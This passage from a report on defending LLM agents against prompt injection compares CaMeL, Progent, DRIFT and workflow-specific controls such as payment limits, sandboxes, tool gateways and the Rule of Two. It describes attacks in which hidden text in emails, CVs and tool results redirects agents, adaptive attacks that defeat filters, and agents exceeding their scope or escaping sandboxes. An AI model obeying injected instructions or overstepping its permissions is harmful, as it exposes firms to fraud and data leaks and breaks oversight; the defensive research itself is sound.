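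CaMeL also requires someone to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write code to handle that output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, explains this requirement and describes the work as a modest, one-off job for a given set of tools.

AgentDojo's original attacks are now too weak to distinguish between defences. *The Devil in the Context* (2026) ran a selection of them on a recent model, and none succeeded, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With a filter that uses a second model to remove injected instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. These figures would all fit a test of 40 cases, in which the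 filter would have allowed two more successful attacks than CaMeL and completed 25 more tasks.

### Attackers who adapt to the design

Many model-based defences looked better than they were because they were tested against a fixed list of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues examined whether the same was true of defences outside the model by testing Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes these rules and updates them as the agent works. Their adaptive attack tried to exploit this by presenting a malicious action as a necessary step that had already been approved.

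Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% with no defence to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only eight user tasks from each of three settings. In one setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers suspect the polite wording of their adaptive attack made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

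*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of ten defences on five models. Another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, based only on which versions had succeeded. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard, a filter that detects injected text, rose from zero to 28.0%. The rate for DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan but uses a language model to judge changes to it, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

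CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an email can deceive a filter, but CaMeL tracks where text came from, which rewording doesn't change. Ma and colleagues therefore consider CaMeL immune to rewording if its policies are correct. They say the same of ROPE, another design that tracks data, though some of them helped to create it. CaMeL reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

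The tests also showed that vague requests are more dangerous. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But Progent and DRIFT achieved this partly because they often allowed only tools that read data, which left the agent unable to do the job.

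Another test, *INFUSE* (2026), adapted CaMeL and Progent to control agents through the command shell, where an agent types commands to the operating system. Neither version reduced attack success by a statistically significant amount, though *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations. A likely explanation is that one shell command can do almost anything, so monitoring commands reveals little about their purpose or the source of their data.

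### When the plan has to change

CaMeL's fixed plan protects the agent from outside instructions but also prevents it from responding to what it discovers. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to chart last week's sales from a billing service. The service replies that its old web address has been replaced. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and change its request, but an agent with a fixed plan may keep repeating the call that failed.

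A plan can include alternatives, such as searching the correspondence if an invoice has no order number, but nobody can list every possible problem in advance. Debugging software is particularly hard to plan because each repair can reveal a different fault. Alternatives also add a security risk, since an attacker who controls the data may be able to control which path the agent takes.

AgentDojo largely hides this weakness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan while working, so a design that never changes its plan can score well. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions in outside content, so a defence loses little by ignoring all instructions there. In real work, an agent may need to follow some of them, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

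Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
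| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent also completed no tasks, and a firm has no use for such an agent. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that required replanning, so the result doesn't mean that CaMeL would fail at all office work. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which ruled out one way of handling exceptions. Some of the researchers had helped create DRIFT, which performed best of the three defences in the table.

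Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, completed 55.0% of the tasks when it was not under attack, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach. This may be true for low-risk tasks, but a firm is unlikely to accept a 9.0% attack success rate for an agent that makes payments.

Xiang and colleagues think general-purpose agents must be able to change both their plans and their permissions. This lets outside data influence the plan again, so the system has to distinguish reasonable changes from malicious ones. They would use a language model for some of these decisions but show it only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw email or web page. They accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks unlikely to succeed and other attacks require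 a lot of effort.

### Adding these controls to products

Some of these controls are already in products. Claude Code combines its model-based action checker with permission rules and optional operating-system isolation. Isolation restricts what an agent can access, but information-flow control is still needed to restrict what the agent does with data it is allowed to read.

The designs differ in how much a firm would have to change. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. Progent is easier to add partly because it examines only the tool and its arguments. It doesn't record where those arguments came from, so it can't tell an account number in a fraudulent email from one in the vendor database.

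### Whether capable agents will find the gaps

Critics object that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in any boundary, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident seems to support them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't show that containment is impossible. The paper says the boundary was incomplete, because the shared package service could make internet requests that the models could not.

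The diagnosis is plausible, but anyone defending a failed boundary can say afterwards that it was incomplete. Evidence that engineers can find such gaps before an agent does would strengthen the reply. The paper acknowledges that a complete boundary is difficult to build and test, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. The trusted parts must also withstand attacks by the model, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

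Its better argument is that written rules are easier to examine and improve than a model's behaviour. Engineers can explain why a rule blocked an action and check the monitor against its specification. If they remove a permission and the monitor works correctly, every action that was forbidden remains forbidden. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because a change that stops one attack may make another easier.

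The objection is therefore much stronger for some agents than for others. An invoice agent may need a mailbox, two databases and a payment service, and engineers can examine the routes between them. A coding agent that installs packages and runs arbitrary commands has far more routes to examine.

### What the guarantees cover

If CaMeL works as intended, outside text can't add a step to the agent's program, and no value can reach a tool in a way that the policy forbids. This holds however persuasive the text is. It depends on several assumptions:

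- The user's request is trustworthy. If a clerk pastes part of a fraudulent email into the request, CaMeL treats it as the clerk's own words.
- The labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in FIDES's deployed form, data counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.
- The policy forbids the right things. A rule that restricts only the recipient leaves the amount open to manipulation.
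- The trusted software has no serious faults, and every action passes through it.

Even when all of these hold, confidential data can leak indirectly. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only if a rival's secret bid is below $10,000. The message may contain nothing confidential, but the supplier can still learn something about the bid from its arrival. FIDES controls only the direct movement of data, so it doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from communicating with outsiders once it had read anything confidential. CaMeL's creators demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered.

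A stronger guarantee is possible in theory. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that can represent CaMeL, and proves noninterference. Noninterference generally means that restricted inputs cannot affect outputs that should be independent of them. In the paper's email example, an injected prompt can't change the message's subject or body. The proof applies to the mathematical model, so a firm would still have to show that its software behaves the same way.

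None of these designs makes an agent's text reliable, so they would not stop phishing emails from putting false bank details in an assistant's summary.

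## The case for securing each workflow separately

A firm that only wants an agent to pay its invoices doesn't need a design that can handle every request. It already knows where invoices come from, which systems the work involves and what a correct result looks like, so it can set limits on the result and enforce them outside the model. Even if an attacker takes full control of the model, the worst outcome is the most harmful sequence of actions that those limits allow.

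Suppose the payment service accepts only bank accounts on file, pays each purchase order once and never above its amount, and stops at $20,000 a day. A hijacked invoice agent can't pay a stranger. It can still pay real suppliers too early or for goods that never arrived, and the most it can wrongly pay out is the smaller of

total value of open purchase orders

and

$20,000 × working days until somebody notices

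If the firm has $60,000 in open orders and checks its payments every five working days, its losses are limited to $60,000. The money would go to companies the firm knows and can ask for a refund. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks succeed, which varies widely across the benchmarks.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on today's kind of language model. It instead considers which useful agents developers can build safely now. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

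### From proposal to production

OpenAI's guide for CISOs covers most of what an accounts department would need before its invoice agent handles real money. The work starts with a threat model, which describes how an attack or a mistake could cause harm. OpenAI advises security teams to trace each path from untrusted text to a consequential action and find the independent control that limits the result. For the invoice agent, one path runs from a supplier's email, through the account number in it, to a payment. Another runs from that email to a reply that discloses a competitor's prices. The team also records who owns each control and which changes, such as a new tool, require another review. A threat model covers only the paths that people think of, and a team could easily overlook the payment's reference field.

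The agent then gets its own identity. If it used a clerk's login, it could open everything the clerk can open, and the logs would attribute its actions to the clerk. Microsoft (2026) recommends that each agent also have a named owner and an explicit purpose. But a separate identity doesn't restrict the agent by itself. Microsoft warns in its documentation that its login system allows every token request from an agent unless the customer has set a policy that blocks unapproved ones. Microsoft's system also keeps the login credentials for a group of agent identities in a "blueprint", and the security company Compass Security points out that an attacker who compromised the blueprint might affect the whole group.

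When a clerk asks the agent to process an invoice from Harlow Paper, the system creates a token for that task, tied to the clerk and the running agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each covering one resource and one action, such as reading Harlow's purchase order. This would have prevented the earlier failure in which a request to summarise an inbox ended in a payment, because the payment service would have rejected a credential that covered only reading. A token can also limit which data the agent can see. In an example on Microsoft's developer blog, a tool server takes a customer number and a region from the token and returns only matching records, whatever the agent requests.

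Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but a manipulated agent can still misuse a valid credential within its scope. It is also safer if the agent never sees the credential. McKerchar describes a separate program that fetches the credential and adds it to the agent's request. But the agent still writes the request, so it could send the credential to an attacker's server. In McKerchar's stronger version, the agent chooses only a tool and its parameters, and the program fixes the address and everything else in the request. The agent then can't use a service until someone has set it up this way.

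The firm also keeps a register of approved tools, which lists each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks anything that isn't on the register, so an agent can't adopt a tool merely because it found one. If an update gives an approved tool a new action, the gateway blocks that action until the owner has reviewed it. The register doesn't prevent an agent from using an approved tool badly.

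A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The invoice agent needs the mailbox, the purchase orders, the vendor database, the payment service and the model provider, so the firm can block everything else. An injected instruction to upload the vendor list to an unknown website would then fail. But the agent must be able to email suppliers, so it could still send the list to one of them. McKerchar notes that sandboxing does not protect against misuse of the tools an agent needs for its job, and that some agents have escaped from their sandboxes.

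### Limits at the payment system

OpenAI advises firms to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment service should therefore enforce the rules on accounts, amounts and daily totals, because every payment passes through it, whichever route the request took. It could also generate the reference field from the invoice number, which would stop the agent from hiding a confidential price there. The subscription renewal would fail because it has no purchase order, and the agent would have to ask a manager to approve the new commitment.

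These rules depend on accurate supplier records, so changing a supplier's account should be a separate workflow with its own check, such as a phone call to a number already on file. The invoice agent should not have permission to make that change.

Logs allow the firm to investigate what an agent did, though they don't prevent anything. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it, and what changed. Logging full prompts and emails would help explain an action, but it would also create a new store of private data, so OpenAI suggests keeping as little of that content as possible.

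The firm must also be able to both stop the agent and revoke its access, because ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway. OpenAI recommends practising both before giving an agent broad autonomy. These controls limit a long-running attack, such as a series of small payments overnight, but they wouldn't help against an error as quick as the PocketOS deletion.

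### Sorting workflows by the Rule of Two

A large firm may have hundreds of proposed agents and can't start each review from nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which McKerchar cites, offers a quick way to sort them. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule lets an agent combine at most two of three properties in a session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change things outside itself. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context, so nothing it has read carries over. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should work under supervision rather than autonomously, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

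Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant reads websites and has access to the traveller's private details, so it needs confirmation before booking anything and opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant can read any website and send information anywhere, so it works in a browser with no logged-in accounts and little private data. An internal coding agent can change sensitive systems, so the firm filters what it reads according to who wrote it.

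The invoice agent has all three properties. The firm could accept invoices only from trusted suppliers, but a criminal might take over a supplier's account. It could also have a clerk release each payment, or treat the payment service's checks as the reliable validation that Meta allows, at least for routine invoices. Relying on checks seems reasonable for payments, where software can compare an account number with a record. It is less convincing for the agent's replies to suppliers, because no simple check can establish that an email contains nothing confidential.

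An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. It might begin by searching the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An instruction it picked up on the web could still mislead it, but it couldn't send the files out.

The rule is useful for sorting agents but doesn't measure how much harm each could do. A lunch-ordering agent and a treasury agent might both have all three properties. Meta also acknowledges that an agent with only two can still make mistakes, hold excessive privileges or give users false information.

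### Choosing a design pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and describe how to build an agent once a firm knows what the workflow requires. Their six patterns restrict agents in different ways. Two are already familiar: the split between a privileged and a quarantined model, and CaMeL's program-writing approach.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
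| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support chatbot sends a customer the link to their last order | Trigger an action that is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | An assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of that email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | An agent finds this month's invoices in a folder | Get its own document misclassified |
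| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text for a model that has them | An assistant drafts a reply to an email | Corrupt the draft |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any outside data | A booking agent compares hotels | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | A car dealer's chatbot gives a price | Influence the database search |

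The map-reduce pattern suits a task close to the invoice agent's, in which an agent must find files containing this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. In the safer design, an isolated model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Software collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes the email. An attacker can then only get the malicious file marked as an invoice, and they could already get a file marked that way by submitting a real invoice.

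This works only if the model that writes the email never reads the files. Even the filenames could be dangerous, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say an attacker may control them in a similar case. The software should therefore attach the files itself and tell the model only how many there are.

The right pattern depends on the workflow. A fixed plan protects the schedule email fairly well because the recipient can't change, but it works badly for an assistant that organises files on a computer. If the plan lets the assistant search for and move files, an injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive without adding a step to the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns for this reason. Their ten case studies compare possible designs and don't measure attacks on working systems, so a firm still has to test whatever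 it builds.

### Proposing a change and deploying it

Small differences in permission can matter more than the choice of model. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent can inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that other people can review. The repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the agent obeys, the repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent has no permission to merge its work into the main code. The attack may waste time or produce a bad proposal, but it doesn't reach customers.

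Two coding agents might have the same model and instructions, but one can only propose a code change while the other can deploy it to production within minutes. A firm that reviews "the coding agent" as one product would miss this difference. Reviewing each workflow would lead the firm to decide separately whether an agent can propose changes and whether it can deploy them.

An agent that can only propose changes still leaves much for the reviewer to catch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could refer to a malicious package in its code without downloading it, so that a developer might install it when the program fails to run. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and the agent sees this list instead of the documentation. Few injected instructions would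 survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

GitHub's product for running agents on code repositories separates proposing a change from making it. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company designed the product on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent has read-only access to GitHub and holds no secrets, and a separate component stores the changes it requests. After the agent finishes, fixed checks remove forbidden operations, unwanted content and anything that looks like a secret. The workflow's author can set limits, such as a maximum of three pull requests per run.

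These protections depend on the settings, however. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation explains that an author can also configure the feature to merge pull requests automatically. The same product can therefore run both an agent that only proposes changes and one whose changes take effect without human review.

### What a firm builds once

An invoice agent and a coding agent use most of the same controls with different settings, so securing each workflow separately doesn't require rebuilding every control.

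| Control | Built once for the firm | Decided for each workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A system that issues and revokes agents' credentials | The owner, the purpose and the data the agent may use |
| Tools | A register and a gateway | Which tools and which actions |
| Sandbox | Isolated machines and a network filter | Which files and addresses |
| Results | A way to hold an action until it passes a check | Amounts, permitted changes and who approves exceptions |
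| Logs | Collection, storage and search | What counts as suspicious and who responds |

OpenAI manages its own coding agents this way. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that allows expected addresses, blocks others (such as the text-sharing site Pastebin), and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can vary the settings by team, but developers can't switch off a required control the way some Cursor users did. OpenAI doesn't report how many incidents these controls have prevented.

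The payment company Stripe has an internal server that offers nearly 500 tools to hundreds of agents, and each agent requests only the few relevant to its task. Stripe's *Minions* notes that a new tool becomes available to all the agents as soon as an engineer adds it. This saves work, but it makes the choice of tools for each agent an important security setting. A faulty gateway or a careless default in the shared system would weaken every workflow at once, much as a flaw in a widely used model does.

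Filling in the right-hand column of the table requires people who understand the work. A security engineer can build the payment gateway, but only the accounts department knows that Harlow sometimes splits one order across two invoices. A rule allowing only one payment per order would therefore block a legitimate payment.

### Results from Stripe, C3 AI and Coupa

Stripe's "minions" are coding agents that work unsupervised until they have a change to propose. Each week, Stripe merges more than 1,300 of their pull requests, which people review but which contain no human-written code. Each agent works on its own cloud machine, without access to real customer data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Because a mistake affects only that machine, the agent has full permissions there and never stops to ask for confirmation. Ordinary code handles predictable steps such as checking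 code style and uploading the change. After at most two rounds of the full automated tests, the work goes to an engineer.

These figures show that closely confined agents can do a great deal of useful work, but not how well the confinement resists attack, because Stripe doesn't report attempted injections, harmful proposals or the share of changes that reviewers rejected.

The software company C3 AI uses agents much like the one in this report's example. Levi (2026), a product manager there, describes them in *How C3 AI's Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls*. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires public companies to keep traceable financial records. One agent matches each invoice line to a purchase order, and another checks the supplier's earlier invoices for duplicates. Ordinary software does the rest, such as retrieving records and attaching the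 PDF. Ambiguous invoices go to a person.

C3 AI started with a narrow range of invoices and set its thresholds to favor skipping an invoice over posting a wrong one. Most invoices still go through a person. In Levi's example, an analyst forwards the invoice to the agent, so someone has seen the email before the agent reads it. This makes an attack harder, although Levi is concerned with errors and audits and doesn't discuss injected instructions. C3 AI sells the product, and Levi reports neither an accuracy rate nor the number of invoices processed. The published article still contains two editorial notes marking where such figures should have gone.

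Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, reports that its payment agent prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks. One company spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week. CFOtech attributes all of these figures to a single customer.

PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* explains that a person or a separate system must approve each release before any money moves, although Coupa describes the agent as autonomous. An average batch contained 171 payments worth $1.4 million in total. If a person approves a whole batch at once, the approval is a weak check on any single payment, so the firm still needs rules for checking each one. Coupa does not report an error or fraud rate.

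### When limits remove the value

Vendors of permission software argue that restrictions like these often defeat the purpose of an agent. Okta writes that an agent confined to one system is "safe but useless", because people want agents to combine information from several systems. Oso's *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose* criticises firms that let agents read but never act, and says such policies produce no productivity gains. McKerchar, who favours strict controls, has also seen pilot projects fail because of them.

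Stripe's agents are a good counterexample to the broadest form of this complaint, since they can't touch production yet produce over a thousand changes a week. But coding is unusually suited to such limits, because a proposed change is valuable before anyone deploys it. A drafted reply to a customer with an urgent problem loses much of its value if nobody sends it promptly.

Oso proposes narrowing an agent's permissions as it works. In its example, once a lawyer's email assistant has read a client's email, it may write only to the people in that conversation. It can follow up with the client but can't pass the client's secrets to the opposing side. This is a practical form of information-flow control, and it keeps the assistant more useful than a ban on sending would. The rule becomes restrictive when the assistant reads several conversations. If it has read emails from two clients, applying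 the rule consistently would let it write only to people in both conversations, possibly just the lawyer. The firm could start a new session for each client, but then the assistant couldn't compare their schedules.

### When approved tools combine

Reviewing tools one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Okta points out that in EchoLeak, Copilot had permission for every step, including reading the files and contacting the Microsoft addresses through which the data left. Oso describes a similar attack on Notion AI, an assistant for documents and notes. Invisible text in a job applicant's CV made the assistant read internal documents and put their contents into web searches. A reviewer considering each tool separately might reasonably have approved both document access and web search.

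OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately. This is feasible for an invoice agent with five tools, but harder when the combination spans several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this problem by analysing permissions across a firm's agents before they run.

Suppose the invoice agent can copy a supplier's comments into the vendor database, and a separate reporting agent reads that database and emails summaries to outside accountants. An attacker could put an instruction in a comment for the reporting agent to read. If the firm classed its database as trusted, the reporting agent would satisfy the Rule of Two, and a review of either workflow alone could miss this attack. To catch it, the firm has to treat anything an agent has copied from an outside source as untrusted, even after it enters the firm's records.

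### Work without a list

Securing each workflow separately suits general-purpose agents least. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A firm that adopts them gets a set of narrow agents, and an employee with an unusual request must do the work by hand or wait for somebody to build another agent.

How much the firm loses by fixing an agent's plan in advance depends on how often the firm's work is unpredictable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, outside information changes the plan in every task, and agents with fixed plans completed none. Neither group measured how common such tasks are in an ordinary office.

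Stripe's experience suggests that a firm doesn't have to list every task. Engineers can ask a minion to fix almost anything in the code without anyone writing down the steps beforehand. The limits still work because every task ends in a pull request, which tests and a reviewer can check. An assistant that emails a client, moves money and then reorganises a shared drive doesn't end in one kind of result, so the firm would need rules for each kind of action and for how they may be combined.

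## Can security rules be written for tasks not known in advance?

A firm can use one reference monitor, the component that checks every action, for all of its agents, but the rules it enforces depend on the task. When a firm secures one workflow at a time, somebody who knows the work writes the rules before the agent starts. A general-purpose agent may receive a task that nobody anticipated, so someone or something has to write the rules after the request arrives. Securing agents for general use, rather than one workflow at a time, depends on whether software can write these rules reliably.

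Security rules for a phone app can be written in advance because the app does much the same things every day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that Android offers a set of permissions, the developer selects the ones the app needs, and the user sees them when installing the app. An agent has no equivalent of the app developer. Its permissions have to come from a sentence the user has just typed, and they may have to change as the agent learns more about the task.

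### One request as a policy

Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent to "settle this month's overdue invoices". A payment service can't enforce that sentence. It needs conditions that software can check, for example:

- The agent may read the invoice ledger, the purchase orders and the supplier records.
- It may pay an invoice whose due date fell earlier this month, if the firm hasn't already paid it and nobody has disputed it.
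- Each payment must equal the outstanding amount and go to the account on file.
- The agent may do nothing else.

Almost every condition in this policy is a guess about what the manager meant.

| Words | Possible meanings | What a loose guess allows | What a strict guess blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this month's" | Due this month, received this month, or unpaid as of this month | Paying an old invoice that the firm is deliberately withholding | With 30-day terms, nearly everything, since an invoice received this month isn't overdue yet |
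| "overdue" | Past the date on the invoice, or past the date in the contract | Early payment to a supplier who printed an earlier date | A supplier who recently agreed shorter terms |
| "invoices" | All of them, or only those with a purchase order | Paying for goods that nobody ordered | The electricity bill |
| "settle" | Pay the original amount, or pay it with late fees | Any late fee that a supplier claims | The last few dollars, so the invoice stays overdue |

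*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls such a request underspecified, meaning that its words and the available context don't determine a single sequence of actions. The same request could be clear if the firm's accounting manual defined "overdue" and the agent could consult it. Firms can therefore remove some uncertainty by writing down their conventions.

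An experiment on coding agents suggests that missing conventions cause more errors than weak models do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files. Each product has a permission checker, a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the scope allowed by the benchmark's answer key, and the checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's files.

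Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger checking model didn't reduce the errors in Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them in Claude Code only because the new model refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, such as an instruction to delete only the user's own files. The checkers approved 8–26% of the same out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents restarted the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

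This is good evidence that agents and checkers can follow a clear rule. But Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, so somebody already knew the right scope. Users can supply some of that scope by making specific requests. For requests with a named target, at most 3% of runs included an out-of-scope action, compared with 34–63% for requests with a range of tickets.

The results also qualify the earlier finding that Claude Code's checker blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Deleting a colleague's old files appears harmless if the checker has no information about whose files the user meant.

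### Rules written by a model

If users won't state the scope, a model could try to infer it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed the best-known system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request and the list of tools into rules. Each rule names a tool and may set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
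2. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this stage, so an attacker's text can't influence the decision.
3. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones.

Write A(*P*) for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

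A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

A change counts as a restriction only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, the invoice agent's first policy might allow payments to any account on file. Once the agent has read the ledger, the model can restrict payments to the six suppliers with overdue invoices, which takes effect immediately. If an email then leads the model to add a stranger's account, the solver detects an expansion, and somebody has to approve it.

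Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone, and to 1.0% with updates, even though the researchers approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

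People would probably have to approve very little on tasks like AgentDojo's, where only 6% of the updates were expansions. Few of those tasks require the agent to change its plan. Every task on Li and colleagues' benchmark does, and agents using Progent completed at most a quarter of them. An office whose work is less predictable than AgentDojo's tasks would probably have either many more requests for approval or many more unfinished tasks.

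The solver also can't check whether the first policy was right. If that policy allows payments to any account, a fraudulent email could cause the model to change it to allow payments only to the fraudster's account. Because the old policy already allowed those payments, the change counts as narrowing and takes effect without approval.

Xiang and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Progent for passing outside text directly to the model that updates the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly warns that malicious tool results could loosen the rules during an update. The solver addresses this only if somebody reviews the expansions. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Fei, Fei and colleagues tested Progent with a notice that presented an attacker's bank account as ordinary data. In 8 of 80 sessions,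 a rule update added a payment to that account.

Progent also lets a firm write fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. A firm can usually list its agents' tools even when it can't list their tasks, so it can, for example, forbid payments to accounts that aren't on file, whatever the request. The model then only has to decide which of the remaining actions a task needs, and its mistakes can do less harm.

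### How accurate the rules are

Attack tests are a poor measure of a policy's accuracy, because they reveal an unnecessary permission only if an attack happens to use it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead asked each defence directly about actions that the agent never attempted. They generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and weighted each unnecessary action by its potential harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A defence's score is

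leakage = weight of unnecessary actions allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary actions tested

Suppose a test offers one unneeded file and one payment to a stranger. A policy that allows only the file has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/28, or about 96%. Sharma and colleagues also count how many necessary actions each defence allows, because a policy that blocked everything would have no leakage.

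In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. The table shows whether each defence would have allowed the correct amount and three wrong ones.

| Defence | Model making the decisions | 1,200 (correct) | 12,000, sent as text | 0 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
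| Permission Assistant | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| CaMeL | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| AC4A | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AC4A | Haiku 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code auto mode | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | Not tested | Blocked | Blocked |

Permission Assistant, a model that predicts whether a user would permit an action, was the only defence to get all four right. AC4A, which writes its policy once per task, went from allowing everything to blocking everything when the model changed. A firm could therefore change its security rules unintentionally by updating its model.

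Across all the tasks, two defences had almost identical leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed, so tight rules don't have to make an agent useless. These scores are somewhat uncertain because AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the correct answers, while the rest follow from how Sharma and colleagues built the tests. The scores also shifted when the researchers repeated the questions.

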